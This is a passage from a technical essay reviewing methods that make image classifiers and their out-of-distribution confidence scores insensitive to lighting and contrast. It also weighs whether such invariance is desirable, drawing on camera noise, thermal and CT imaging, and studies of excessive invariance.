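Changing the input to ax + b leaves x̃ unchanged and turns σ and μ into aσ and aμ + b, so f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b. The paper also proves the converse, that every function with this property can be written in the wrapper's form. Since every image is x = σx̃ + μ, such a function must satisfy f(x) = σ f(x̃) + μ, which is the wrapper with g = f. Unlike the earlier construction, which constrained every layer, the wrapper allows g to contain attention and layer normalisation.

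The paper's experiments all test image restoration, mostly removing noise from photographs. Networks trained at one noise level performed much better at others when wrapped. The wrapped network took 0.033 seconds per training batch, compared with 0.034 for the plain network and 0.054 for one built from constrained layers. These results show that standardisation adds little computation time and works with transformers, but they aren't evidence about classification.

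For a classifier, restoring the intensity in the last step would be a mistake. If the classifier computed its logits as z_k = σ g_k(x̃) + μ, the predicted class would stay fixed, but σ would act on MSP like an inverse temperature, and the maximum logit would change with both σ and μ. Plain per-image standardisation doesn't restore the intensity, so the scores stay fixed as well.

### Networks without biases

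If a network has no biases (additive constants), multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its logits by the same number, so the predicted class can't change. Geng and colleagues trained such networks alongside ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 without biases had 73.8% accuracy both on the original test images and on the same images multiplied by 0.1, while the ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 75.4% to 47.3%.

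Removing the biases lowers accuracy by 1.6 points at full contrast, so it improves overall accuracy only if enough images have low contrast. In a mixture of normal images and images scaled by 0.25, on which the ordinary network gets 66.7%, the network without biases is more accurate overall once about 18% of the images are scaled. At a factor of 0.1, about 6% is enough. On the smaller datasets, removing the biases lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, and raised it slightly on MNIST.

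Removing the biases also means removing batch normalisation, which may lower accuracy. For ImageNet, Geng and colleagues mainly used Fixup, which makes deep networks trainable without normalisation by shrinking the initial weights inside each block and starting each block's last layer at zero. They left out the additive constants that Fixup normally includes. For CIFAR-100 they removed batch normalisation from a ResNet-18, and the version with biases reached only 67.6% accuracy. Other researchers, discussed below, report about 77% for an ordinary ResNet-18 on the same dataset, but they trained it for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) rather than 40, so batch normalisation can't account for the whole difference. Comparing the versions with and without biases doesn't measure the effect of removing batch normalisation, because both versions lack it.

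Geng and colleagues also ran a control that weakens the case for changing the architecture. They trained both kinds of network on images multiplied by the same factors used in testing. For factors from 0.25 down to 0.01, the ordinary networks then did about as well as the ones without biases. The ordinary networks still failed at 0.001 and 0.0001, but those factors do not matter in practice, because the whole range from black to white would span less than one grey level of an ordinary image file. Networks without biases still have the advantages that they need no such training data and that their invariance is certain.

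It is easy to read too much into the name "scalar invariant", which Geng and colleagues give these networks. The invariance covers the class and nothing else. Suppose a 1,000-class network gives a familiar object a logit of 15 and every other class 0:

| a | Logit of the top class | Predicted class | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Correct | 0.9997 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | Correct | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | Correct | 0.0045 |

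At a = 0.1 the classifier still labels the image correctly, but almost any threshold on MSP or the maximum logit would flag it as out-of-distribution. The classifier can therefore be 73.8% accurate at that contrast while the detector rejects nearly every image.

Adding an offset can still change the predicted class, and so can darkening a photograph before dataset standardisation. Subtracting each image's own channel means first would prevent both changes.

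### A last stage that divides out the scale

Tygert and colleagues took the further step of fixing the score. Their network subtracts the image's mean, then applies convolutions, absolute values and averages, all of which pass a factor a straight through. It also uses the standard deviation of the pixels as one extra feature, which scales by a as well. In place of a softmax, the last stage multiplies the features by a matrix to get a vector y and divides it by its length:

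z = y/‖y‖

Each class has a target vector t_j of length 1, and the network predicts the class whose target is nearest to z. In the simplest version t_j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The squared distance is then

‖z − t_j‖² = 1 + 1 − 2 z·t_j = 2 − 2z_j

so the largest entry of z wins, and its size can serve as the confidence. If y is (2, 1, 0), then z is (0.89, 0.45, 0). Halving the contrast halves y and leaves z unchanged, whereas MSP for the same numbers falls from 0.67 to 0.51. The mean subtraction takes care of b and the division takes care of a, so both the class and the confidence are exactly fixed.

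They compared this stage with the ordinary softmax on CIFAR-10, MNIST and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using two network sizes for each. Its error rates were about the same or slightly lower in five of the six comparisons, and it needed a similar amount of computation. The networks were small even for 2015, and the ImageNet subset had only 100 training images per class. The tests measured accuracy, not the effect of light or the detection of unfamiliar images.

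Dividing the logits by their length can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. In the dog and cat classifier from earlier, the familiar dog had logits of (10, 3.6), the slipper (2.5, 0.9) and the crocodile (4.8, 6.4). After the division, their largest entries are 0.94, 0.94 and 0.80. The crocodile still looks unfamiliar because its features point in an unusual direction. The slipper now gets exactly the same score as the dog, because it differed only in having weaker features.

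Standardising the photograph avoids or greatly reduces this drawback. Suppose the layers that produce the features are homogeneous, and poor light has reduced a dog's features from (6, 8, 0) to (1.5, 2, 0). Standardisation restores the photograph's contrast, which returns the features to (6, 8, 0). A slipper photographed in good light may also have features (1.5, 2, 0), but its photograph already has normal contrast, so its features don't change and its logits stay low. Standardisation can treat the two photographs differently because it measures contrast from the pixels, whereas the features alone are identical. The method can still fail when low contrast comes from the content, as with a slipper on a plain carpet, because standardisation then strengthens the slipper's features too.

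### Training on varied contrast

The alternative to an exact rule is to show the network many contrasts and let it learn. In work that agrees with Geng and colleagues' control, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019), in *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks*, took five networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them for five more epochs at a very low learning rate. They gave each training image a random contrast c between 1% and 100%, using

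x′ = cx + (1 − c)/2

This pulls every pixel towards mid-grey and not towards the image's own mean, so a dark picture gets brighter as it gets flatter. Accuracies in per cent, before and after the extra training, were as follows for three of the networks:

| Contrast | ResNet-50 | InceptionV3 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74 / 74 | 77 / 77 | 70 / 71 |
| 50% | 69 / 74 | 77 / 77 | 69 / 71 |
| 15% | 40 / 74 | 74 / 77 | 53 / 70 |
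| 5% | 7 / 71 | 49 / 75 | 15 / 65 |
| 1% | 0 / 52 | 0 / 60 | 1 / 50 |

The networks lost no performance at full contrast, so this method sacrifices less than removing biases does. Their weights also barely changed, with a correlation above 99.9% between the weights before and after.

They also trained three architectures from scratch under identical conditions, with and without varying the contrast of the training images. The networks trained with varied contrast kept their full accuracy down to 5% contrast and about half of it at 1%. The three trained without it lost accuracy in similar ways, so the large gap between the original ResNet-50 and InceptionV3 probably comes from their training rather than their architecture.

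Networks learn invariance only to the kinds of change present in their training images. Blending with mid-grey can darken a bright picture, but it never takes its average brightness below mid-grey, and it makes dark pictures brighter. Ordinary dimming moves every picture towards black, so these networks may still be sensitive to it. A developer who cares about dimming would have to vary a and b separately.

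The effect on the score is less clear, because the results are accuracies. Training with cross-entropy pushes up the probability of the right class at every contrast, so the extra training should raise MSP on low-contrast pictures of familiar objects. It may also raise MSP on low-contrast pictures of unfamiliar objects. There would then be fewer false alarms but more missed unfamiliar objects, and AUROC could rise or fall.

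### Logarithmic inputs

Taking the logarithm of each pixel value turns scaling into an offset:

log(ax) = log a + log x

If every pixel value is multiplied by a, the difference between the logarithms of two neighbouring pixels is still log x₁ − log x₂, so an edge keeps its strength in dim light. This requires pixel values proportional to the amount of light. Ordinary image files don't store such values, because the standard sRGB encoding applies a nonlinear curve suited to human viewers.

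In 2024, Maxwell, Singhania and colleagues, in *Logarithmic Lenses*, tested the idea on RAW10, a collection of about 10,000 photographs in ten classes such as apples, mugs and stop signs, which they saved as unprocessed sensor data. They trained networks on sRGB images, on linear ones, and on logarithms of the linear values. Then they changed the intensity or the colour balance of the test images at random. Accuracies are in per cent:

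| Network | Test images | sRGB | Linear | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Original | 86.9 | 88.9 | 90.6 |
| ResNet-18 | Random intensity | 72.8 | 76.3 | 87.2 |
| ResNet-18 | Random colour balance | 72.6 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | Original | 91.4 | 91.6 | 91.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | Random intensity | 91.0 | 91.4 | 91.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | Random colour balance | 84.7 | 84.7 | 88.0 |

The evidence that logarithms help with changes of intensity comes only from ResNet-18, since DenseNet-121 hardly reacted to intensity with any kind of input. But the ResNet-18 figures look odd because they are almost the same for intensity as for colour balance, to within about three points in each of the ten classes and for all three inputs. The DenseNet-121 figures differ by several points between the two tests. A mix-up between test sets would explain the match in ResNet-18, although the match may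 not be due to an error. The evidence that logarithms help with changes of colour balance is stronger because it appears in both networks.

The benefit doesn't require sensor data. Maxwell and colleagues also converted ordinary JPEG files by reversing the sRGB curve and then taking logarithms. On test images made this way, the ResNet-18 trained on true logarithms scored 89.9% both with and without random intensity changes.

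An ordinary network isn't forced to ignore the offset log a. Only filters whose weights sum to zero cancel it, so the network has to learn such filters. Maxwell and colleagues describe earlier work that put a fixed edge filter in front of the network. This made the network insensitive to intensity, but accuracy on unaltered images was no better than with sRGB. Their own approach lets the network learn the first layer, and training needed a different optimiser and other new settings. Neither rescaling the logarithms to between 0 and 1 nor centring them on zero worked.

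Standardising each image after taking logarithms would leave both the class and the score exactly unchanged under gamma correction, which standardising the raw pixels can't do. If the light changes x to a xᵞ, a scaling combined with a gamma correction, the logarithm becomes log a + γ log x. This is an offset and a scaling of log x, so the proof for per-image standardisation applies with log x in place of x. However, the method loses exact protection against an added constant b, because log(x + b) doesn't separate into two terms. Pixels at zero would also need special treatment.

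### Normalising logits in the training loss

Several newer methods normalise logits or features to improve detection. This does not necessarily remove the effect of intensity on the score, and the best-known method does nearly the opposite.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, start from the fact that cross-entropy rewards larger logits even for training images that the network already classifies correctly. The norm of the logit vector therefore keeps growing during training, for familiar and unfamiliar images alike, and MSP ends up close to 1 for both. Their method, LogitNorm, divides the logits by their norm inside the loss:

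loss = −log [ exp(z_y/(τ‖z‖)) / Σ_j exp(z_j/(τ‖z‖)) ]

Here y is the correct class and τ is a fixed temperature, 0.04 for CIFAR-10. Doubling all the logits leaves this loss unchanged, so the network can lower it only by changing the direction of the logit vector. At test time they drop the division and calculate MSP from the raw logits.

Training a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with LogitNorm instead of cross-entropy lowered the average FPR95 for MSP on six unfamiliar datasets from 49.5% to 15.7% and raised AUROC from 91.6% to 96.9%. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 75.1% to 85.7%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.7% with LogitNorm and 94.8% with cross-entropy.

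The norm is a large part of the reason. These are the average norms of the logit vectors, with SVHN as the unfamiliar images:

| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.2 |
| Cross-entropy with a penalty on the norm | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.1 |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 3.0 |

The penalty made the norms small without separating the two sets, and its average FPR95 was 57.6%, worse than plain cross-entropy. LogitNorm helps because training no longer rewards long vectors, so the norm can reflect how strongly an image activates the learned features. Zhang and Xiang's cosine classifier, described earlier, had the same effect on the feature norm.

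A score that depends on the norm changes with anything that changes the norm, including contrast, whether the network is trained with LogitNorm or cross-entropy. In a homogeneous network, scaling a CIFAR-10 image of average norm by 0.33 would lower its norm to the SVHN average after LogitNorm training; after cross-entropy training, a factor of 0.85 would be enough. LogitNorm may therefore allow more dimming before a familiar image looks unfamiliar, but the averages don't show how widely the norms vary, and a WideResNet with batch normalisation isn't homogeneous.

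Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found that LogitNorm squeezes the features into a few directions and draws unfamiliar images towards the origin. Their version, ELogitNorm, replaces τ‖z‖ in the loss with the average distance from the feature vector to the boundaries between the predicted class k and the others:

D = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (z_k − z_j)/‖w_k − w_j‖, summing over the other classes

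The numerators are the gaps d_j that determine MSP. If all the weight vectors were equally far apart, D would be proportional to the average gap. There is no τ to choose. For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on ImageNet, MSP gave the following AUROC and FPR95, in per cent:

| Training loss | Similar unfamiliar classes | Dissimilar unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.0 / 65.7 | 85.2 / 51.5 |
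| LogitNorm | 74.6 / 68.6 | 91.5 / 31.3 |
| ELogitNorm | 76.9 / 64.5 | 93.2 / 27.7 |

LogitNorm and ELogitNorm greatly improve detection of images that look unlike the training data, but barely improve detection of new classes that resemble the known ones. This is expected if much of the gain comes from the norm, since an unfamiliar breed of dog activates dog features about as strongly as a familiar one. ELogitNorm barely reduced classification accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it reached 76.7%, compared with 77.3% for cross-entropy and 76.3% for LogitNorm.

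Ding and colleagues' calibration results suggest that one network could provide both kinds of score. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. For ELogitNorm on CIFAR-10, it was 26.7% with the raw logits but 1.8% when they also divided the logits by D at test time. In a network without additive constants, z and D scale together, so the divided logits don't depend on contrast. An operator could use the divided logits to judge whether the class is right, and the raw logits, which still carry the norm, to look for unfamiliar objects. The raw logits would still need standardised images.

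### Normalising features at test time

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) removes the feature norm from the score without retraining the classifier. It divides every feature vector by its length before calculating the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. It does this both for the training data used to estimate the averages and the spread and for each new image.

They did this because the ordinary distance works well for some ImageNet networks and badly for others that are just as accurate. On NINCO, its FPR95 was 31.3% with one vision transformer and 58.2% with a more accurate SwinV2 transformer. The method assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud, with the same shape for every class, in which case the feature norms should vary little. In the SwinV2 network they varied a lot, both within and between classes, and images with larger norms got larger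 distances whether or not they were familiar.

To confirm this, Müller and Hein rescaled the feature vectors of unfamiliar images without changing their directions. The images became easier to detect when the vectors were lengthened and harder when they were shortened. For example, suppose two classes have average features of (6, 8, 0) and (6, 0, 8), a third has a short average of (1, 1, 1), and features vary equally in all directions. The crocodile's features, (0, 6, 8), have a squared distance of 72 from the nearest average. At a quarter of the strength, they are (0, 1.5, 2), and their squared distance from the third class's average is only 2.25, so the detector would probably accept them.

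Weak features make MSP and the maximum logit flag a familiar object, but can make the ordinary Mahalanobis distance accept an unfamiliar one. Müller and Hein use the second effect to explain why the distance often fails on plain black or single-colour images, which should be the easiest to reject.

After normalisation, the crocodile's distance is the same at every strength. Müller and Hein found that normalising the features consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet networks, so in these networks the norm hurt this score more than it helped. This agrees with Zhang and Xiang's finding that the norm of an ordinary network was barely better than chance at separating familiar from unfamiliar images. In a network trained with LogitNorm, whose norm separates the two sets well, discarding it would probably do much more harm. The slipper, which differs from a dog only in its norm, becomes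 undetectable here too.

The rescaling test changed the features directly, without changing the photographs. Dimming a photograph multiplies its features by a common factor only in a homogeneous network. In a transformer with biases and position vectors, dimming also changes the features' direction, which normalising their length can't undo. Mahalanobis++ therefore removes one way that intensity affects the score. If applied to the features of a network without biases, it would remove the effect of input scaling completely.

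| Method | Class fixed | Score fixed | Exact or learned | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardising each image | Yes, for any ax + b | Yes | Exact, unless ε is large compared with σ | Retraining; dependence on the background |
| Equivariant wrapper, if applied to logits | Yes, for any ax + b | No | Exact | No measurable slowdown in denoising; untested on classification |
| Network without biases | Yes, for scaling of the network's input | No | Exact | No batch normalisation; 1.6 points of accuracy on ImageNet |
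| Tygert's last stage | Yes, for any ax + b | Yes | Exact | A special network; the norm is lost |
| Training on varied contrast | Nearly, within the range trained on | Not measured | Learned | Five epochs of extra training |
| Logarithmic input | Partly | Not measured | Learned | Training from scratch with new settings |
| LogitNorm and ELogitNorm | No | No | Neither | A new training loss; up to about one point of accuracy |
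| Mahalanobis++ | No | Only if the feature norm alone changes | Exact for the norm | Needs features of the training images; the norm is lost |

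## Whether a robust vision model should ignore global illumination

A developer who can make a classifier's output ignore brightness still has to decide whether it should. The argument that it should has three premises:

1. A global change of light multiplies every pixel value by the same number a.
2. This multiplication does not change what the object is.
3. The output of a robust model should depend only on what the object is.

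If all three are true, the output should be the same for an image x and for ax.

Human vision gives the argument much of its appeal. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner point out that sunlight is about a billion times as bright as starlight, yet people can recognise many objects in both. They say this is because human vision evolved to be more sensitive to contrast than to absolute luminance, the amount of light arriving from a surface. They want the same of machines, partly because self-driving cars have had fatal accidents in low-contrast conditions.

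Geng and colleagues treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, where its brighter and darker copies lie on a straight line from the origin. If every point on that line shows the same object, only the line's direction matters for the class. They compare building this invariance into a network to using convolutions, which build in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the image.

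The comparison with people supports ignoring the factor a on its own, but not every change of the form ax + b. Suppose a mug has a brightness of 0.8 and the table behind it 0.4. The difference relative to the table is (0.8 − 0.4)/0.4 = 1. Halving the light gives 0.4 and 0.2, and the relative difference is still 1. Halving the contrast about their original average gives 0.7 and 0.5, and the relative difference drops to 0.4. An observer sensitive to relative contrast will therefore ignore dimming but notice the loss of contrast caused by fog.

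### What real changes of light do

The claim that light multiplies pixel values is a reasonable approximation for a camera's raw signal if the lamps stay in place and only their strength changes, but it is often wrong for the finished picture. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes several other effects. A bright overhead lamp casts strong shadows, which darken only some pixels. Switching from daylight to artificial light changes the colours. The camera then reduces noise, adjusts the white balance and regrades the colours, and its tone curve is usually not linear.

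Brightening also causes clipping. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, multiplied the pixel values of 50,000 ImageNet pictures by factors from 0.5 to 2.9 and cut off anything above the maximum of 255. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Factor | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80.0 | 76.1 | 72.2 | 58.3 |
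| 1 | 85.8 | 82.5 | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| 1.5 | 80.6 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 63.5 |
| 2 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 66.5 | 48.6 |
| 2.9 | 53.9 | 45.4 | 53.0 | 28.5 |

ResNet-50's 85.8% on the original pictures is about ten points above its usual accuracy on ImageNet test images, so some of these pictures may come from the training set, but the drops in accuracy are still informative. Hu and colleagues describe the visual information as barely changed, which is fair for a factor of 0.5. A factor of 2.9, however, clips every pixel value above about a third of the maximum. Some of the accuracy is therefore lost because the images lose content and some because the networks fail, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

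To make ImageNet-ES, Baek and colleagues displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a completely dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them, varying the camera settings and turning two ceiling lamps on or off. A ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original pictures correctly. On the photographs taken with the lamps on, its accuracy was 79.0% with the best camera settings and 4.5% with the worst. Some photographs had lost the features needed to recognise anything.

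Brightness alone does not determine how much a photograph shows. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) lists the test settings, which include shutter times of 1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second and ISO values of 250, 2,000 and 16,000. The ISO value sets how strongly the camera amplifies its signal. Recorded brightness is roughly proportional to the shutter time multiplied by the ISO value:

| Shutter time | ISO | Relative light collected | Relative recorded brightness |
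|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 s | 250 | 250 | 3.9 |
| 1/60 s | 2,000 | 17 | 2.1 |
| 1/1000 s | 16,000 | 1 | 1 |

Recorded brightness varies by a factor of only about four between these settings, but the amount of light varies by a factor of 250. The last photograph would be much noisier than the first, and no choice of a and b could turn one into the other.

### What dim images lose

Even when multiplication describes the light correctly, a picture file can't store the result exactly. Ordinary files use whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each colour:

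| Factor | White pixel becomes | Levels left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 256 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 27 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Multiplying these values by 0.001 turns the whole photograph black, because even white becomes 0.255, which rounds to 0. Geng and colleagues' networks without biases kept their accuracy at such factors only because the scaled values kept their decimals, which a camera that saves ordinary files cannot record.

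Geng and colleagues think it fair that these networks give every class the same probability when every input value is zero, and say that people also have a uniform belief when they look at a black image. A person would more likely say that there is nothing to see, which a softmax has no way to express. But the uniform output is still useful for detection, because its MSP of 1/1,000 falls below any sensible threshold.

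Noise destroys information well before rounding does. Suppose an object produces a signal of 0.5 and the camera's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 50. If the light becomes 25 times weaker and the noise stays the same, the signal falls to 0.02 and the ratio falls to 2. Standardising the image multiplies both signal and noise by about 25, which restores the signal to 0.5 but raises the noise to 0.25, so the ratio is still 2.

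Part of a real camera's noise comes from the random arrival of light and shrinks with the square root of the light level. If this were the only noise, the signal-to-noise ratio would fall from 50 to 10 rather than to 2. A network can also average over many pixels. If the noise is independent between pixels, averaging 100 of them raises a ratio of 2 to 20, so a large, smooth shape may remain easy to recognise after fine detail such as fur disappears.

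These losses affect how confident a classifier should be. Suppose one measurement distinguishes two equally likely classes. It averages +A for one class and −A for the other, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation s. If the measured value is y, the probability of the first class is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2Ay/s²))

Let A be 0.02 and s be 0.01 in normal light. A classifier trained in that light learns to compute the gap between its two logits by multiplying y by 2A/s² = 400. The table shows the results when y equals the average for the first class. In the last column, the system first rescales the signal to its normal size.

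| Change | Signal | Noise | Correct confidence | Fixed classifier | Fixed classifier after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 |
| Software halves the pixel values | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.9997 | 0.982 | 0.9997 |
| Light halves, noise stays | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.982 | 0.9997 |

An invariant score is right when software dims the image, because no evidence is lost apart from rounding, but it is too high when the room gets darker, because the signal falls relative to the noise. The ordinary classifier is wrong in both cases because its confidence depends on the size of the signal instead of the signal-to-noise ratio. The main problem with extending the argument for invariance from the class to the score is that the correct score depends on why the image is darker.

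A network could learn the correct confidence from training images with realistic noise, but digitally altered images may mislead it. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways. Adding two strong digital augmentation methods raised its accuracy on artificially corrupted images from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. When they made no digital changes to brightness or colour, replacing half of the training images with photographs from the studio where the test images were taken raised ImageNet-ES accuracy from 49.6% to 55.8%. Using the same studio probably helped, and these results concern accuracy, not confidence.

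### Labels that depend on intensity

Multiplying an image's pixel values by a constant does not change whether it shows a dog, but it can change other labels. In a calibrated thermal image, each pixel value stands for a temperature. Suppose half of such an image shows a wall at 20 degrees and the other half a motor at 60. Standardising the image turns the two values into −1 and 1. If the motor overheats to 90 degrees, standardisation again gives −1 and 1, so a classifier meant to detect overheated motors would receive the same input in both cases.

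Medical CT scans have a similar fixed scale, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. A radiologist may need the value on this scale to tell one tissue from another. Overall brightness is also good evidence of whether an outdoor photograph shows day or night, although shadows and street lamps provide other clues.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) assumes an oracle, such as a person, who knows the true label. It defines a change to an input as semantic if it changes the oracle's label and as a nuisance if it doesn't. Whether multiplying an image by a factor *a* is semantic or a nuisance therefore depends on the task as well as on the image.

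They also use an artificial task in which only scale matters. The inputs are points in 100 dimensions that lie on one of two spheres around the origin, with radii of 1 and 10, and the classifier has to predict which sphere a point is on. Every point on the inner sphere has a counterpart in the same direction on the outer sphere. A classifier that ignores scale must give both the same label, so it gets exactly one of each pair right and its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance.

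The natural solution is to compare a point's distance from the origin with 5.5, halfway between the two radii. But 5.5 is an additive constant, and a network without biases has none. Geng and colleagues' geometric argument therefore fails completely on the spheres, and it works for photographs of objects because of a property of those classes.

Colour provides a less artificial comparison. In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) trained networks on red, green and blue digits, with a separate class for each combination of digit and colour. Two networks that ignored colour were 24% and 29% accurate, while an ordinary convolutional network was 72% accurate. A network that identified every digit correctly but had to guess the colour would average only 33%.

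The premise that light doesn't change the label is still a good one for everyday object classes. A developer can check it by asking whether a person would label the same scene differently under a dimmer lamp. If they would for any class, the classifier needs some access to absolute intensity.

### Excessive invariance

Jacobsen and colleagues object more broadly that classifiers already ignore too much. To show this, they built an invertible network, in which each image has its own unique set of outputs, so the computation can run backwards. The first 1,000 outputs are the logits for ImageNet's classes, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the logits from one photograph with the remaining outputs from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it the same 1,000 probabilities as the first photograph.

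MSP and the maximum logit are identical for the two pictures as well, so neither could reveal the substitution. The network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18. Its top-1 error was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for the ResNet-18. A similar attack on an ordinary ResNet-152 produced nearly matching logits for very different pictures. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy, which trains a network to find enough features to predict the label but does not train it to use all of them.

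Making a network resist small changes can make this worse. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) give the example of a digit classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every pixel above 0.5 white. Most small changes to the pixel values then have no effect. But the threshold also erases a faint extra stroke that would turn a 1 into a 4 for a person. This kind of robustness doesn't protect against dimming either. A digit with a brightness of 0.6 vanishes when the image is dimmed by a factor of 0.8, because its new brightness, 0.48, is below the threshold.

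They also attacked trained networks by altering digits until people labeled them differently. The attack succeeded in 55% of cases when it could change a few pixels by any amount, and in 21% when it could change every pixel slightly. On the images where it succeeded, the labels from networks trained to resist small changes matched people's labels less than 58% of the time in the first case and less than 5% in the second.

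These results show that invariance can be harmful, but they are weaker evidence against ignoring illumination. Standardising a greyscale image discards only its mean and standard deviation, and a developer can test beforehand whether any label depends on them. The invariances that Jacobsen and colleagues exposed came from training and were hard to foresee. The objection is strongest when a developer assumes that more invariance always makes a model more robust, or uses one network for several tasks, some of whose labels depend on intensity.

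### Class, features and confidence

A model can be robust without being invariant throughout. Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, call a network robust if its accuracy holds when an image changes, and invariant if its internal activations stay the same. They measure the invariance of a unit with activation f on the original image x and f′ on the altered one as

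h = 1 − |(f′ − f)/(f′ + f)|

An h of 1 means no change. In a network without biases, multiplying the input by a factor a < 1 turns f into af, so h = 2a/(1 + a). This gives 0.67 at a = 0.5 and 0.18 at a = 0.1. The network is still perfectly robust, because the predicted class is the same at every factor, even though its activations are far from invariant.

Jang and colleagues also found that ordinary networks can recognise altered images without having invariant activations. Their training data included altered images, such as blurred or noisy ones, for only some classes. When there were few such classes, the networks recognised altered images of them very well but did badly on altered images of the other classes. The activations can't have been properly invariant, since invariance would have carried over to every class. Invariance emerged only as more classes appeared in altered form.

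Part of the explanation was that the networks learned a shortcut, treating the alteration itself as a sign of the few classes that had it. If all of a wildlife classifier's dark training photographs showed owls, it might similarly label an underexposed fox as an owl. This is a good practical reason to build in invariance to light, or at least to vary the light in every class. However, the experiments did not test dimming, and for changes of colour a few altered classes were enough, perhaps because ordinary photographs already vary in colour.

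So the third premise is convincing if "output" means only the predicted class, but much less so if it also covers the familiarity score. Suppose a lens gathers dirt and lets through 5% less light every month. After two years it passes 0.95²⁴, or 29%, of the original light. An exactly invariant detector would give no warning of this decline until noise or rounding had damaged the images, and by then it might be accepting wrong answers.

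One reply is to keep the class fixed and let confidence fall as evidence disappears. MSP already does this to some extent on real photographs. Baek and colleagues' 2024 study compared average scores with accuracy for 54 combinations of light and camera settings, using an EfficientNet. MSP tended to rise and fall with accuracy. ViM, a newer detector that combines features and logits, was better at finding new classes, but its familiarity scores rose as accuracy approached zero, so it accepted many photographs that the network had misclassified.

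*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced Lens, a camera system that photographs a scene with several settings and keeps the picture with the highest MSP. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over 12 networks. "Best possible" means choosing the best setting for each scene with knowledge of the right answer.

| Pictures | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best possible |
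|---|---|---|---|
| On a screen | 59.8 | 85.6 | 95.4 |
| Printed on paper | 34.2 | 59.8 | 77.3 |

Lens worked much worse with four newer familiarity scores than with MSP. A ResNet-18 reached 73.8% on the screen pictures with MSP and between 47.2% and 53.4% with the others. These results support using confidence as a measure of image quality, but they don't show that confidence should respond to brightness. A score that ignored a and b could still respond to noise, blur and clipping, and it would not favour a photograph just for being brighter. Testing Lens with a network that standardises each image would show whether sensitivity to plain scaling contributes anything.

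The Lens paper acknowledges that when MSP is used this way, an overconfident network can give a poor image a high score. The earlier example with one measurement shows why this is likely in dim light, since both the ordinary and the rescaled classifier were too confident after a real loss of light.

The separate brightness monitor described earlier also addresses most of the failing-camera objection. However, a camera can compensate for a dirty lens by amplifying its signal, which keeps the average brightness normal but increases the noise, so the monitor should record noise and exposure settings as well as the mean pixel value.

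A third option is to use equivariant features, which keep intensity but separate it from content. Lengyel and colleagues did this for hue. Their network applies each filter in three versions, spaced 120 degrees apart around the colour wheel, and records which version responded, so a change of hue moves the response from one version to another. On the coloured digits, this network reached 91%, because it could share what it learned about shapes across colours and still distinguish the colours.

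They also describe earlier networks that do something similar for light. Adding a constant to the input of such a network adds the same constant to every logit. With logarithmic inputs, halving the light therefore lowers the maximum logit by log 2, or about 0.69, and leaves the class and MSP unchanged. The maximum logit would then carry information about exposure that MSP lacks, but a detector that used the maximum logit to find new objects would still raise false alarms in the dark.

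### Whether people meet the standard

Experiments on stimulus energy suggest that people's confidence depends on the strength of an image, which matters if people are the standard for robust vision. Experimenters raise a picture's energy by increasing both its contrast, which makes a task easier, and something that makes it harder, such as noise. They balance the two so that people remain equally accurate. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* (Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) reviews studies in which people became more confident with higher energy even though their accuracy didn't improve.

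In one of these studies, people saw two overlapping striped patterns and judged the direction of the one with the higher contrast. The experimenters raised the contrast of both patterns. In another, people judged the average direction of eight striped patches, and the experimenters raised the contrast of the patches and the variation between them.

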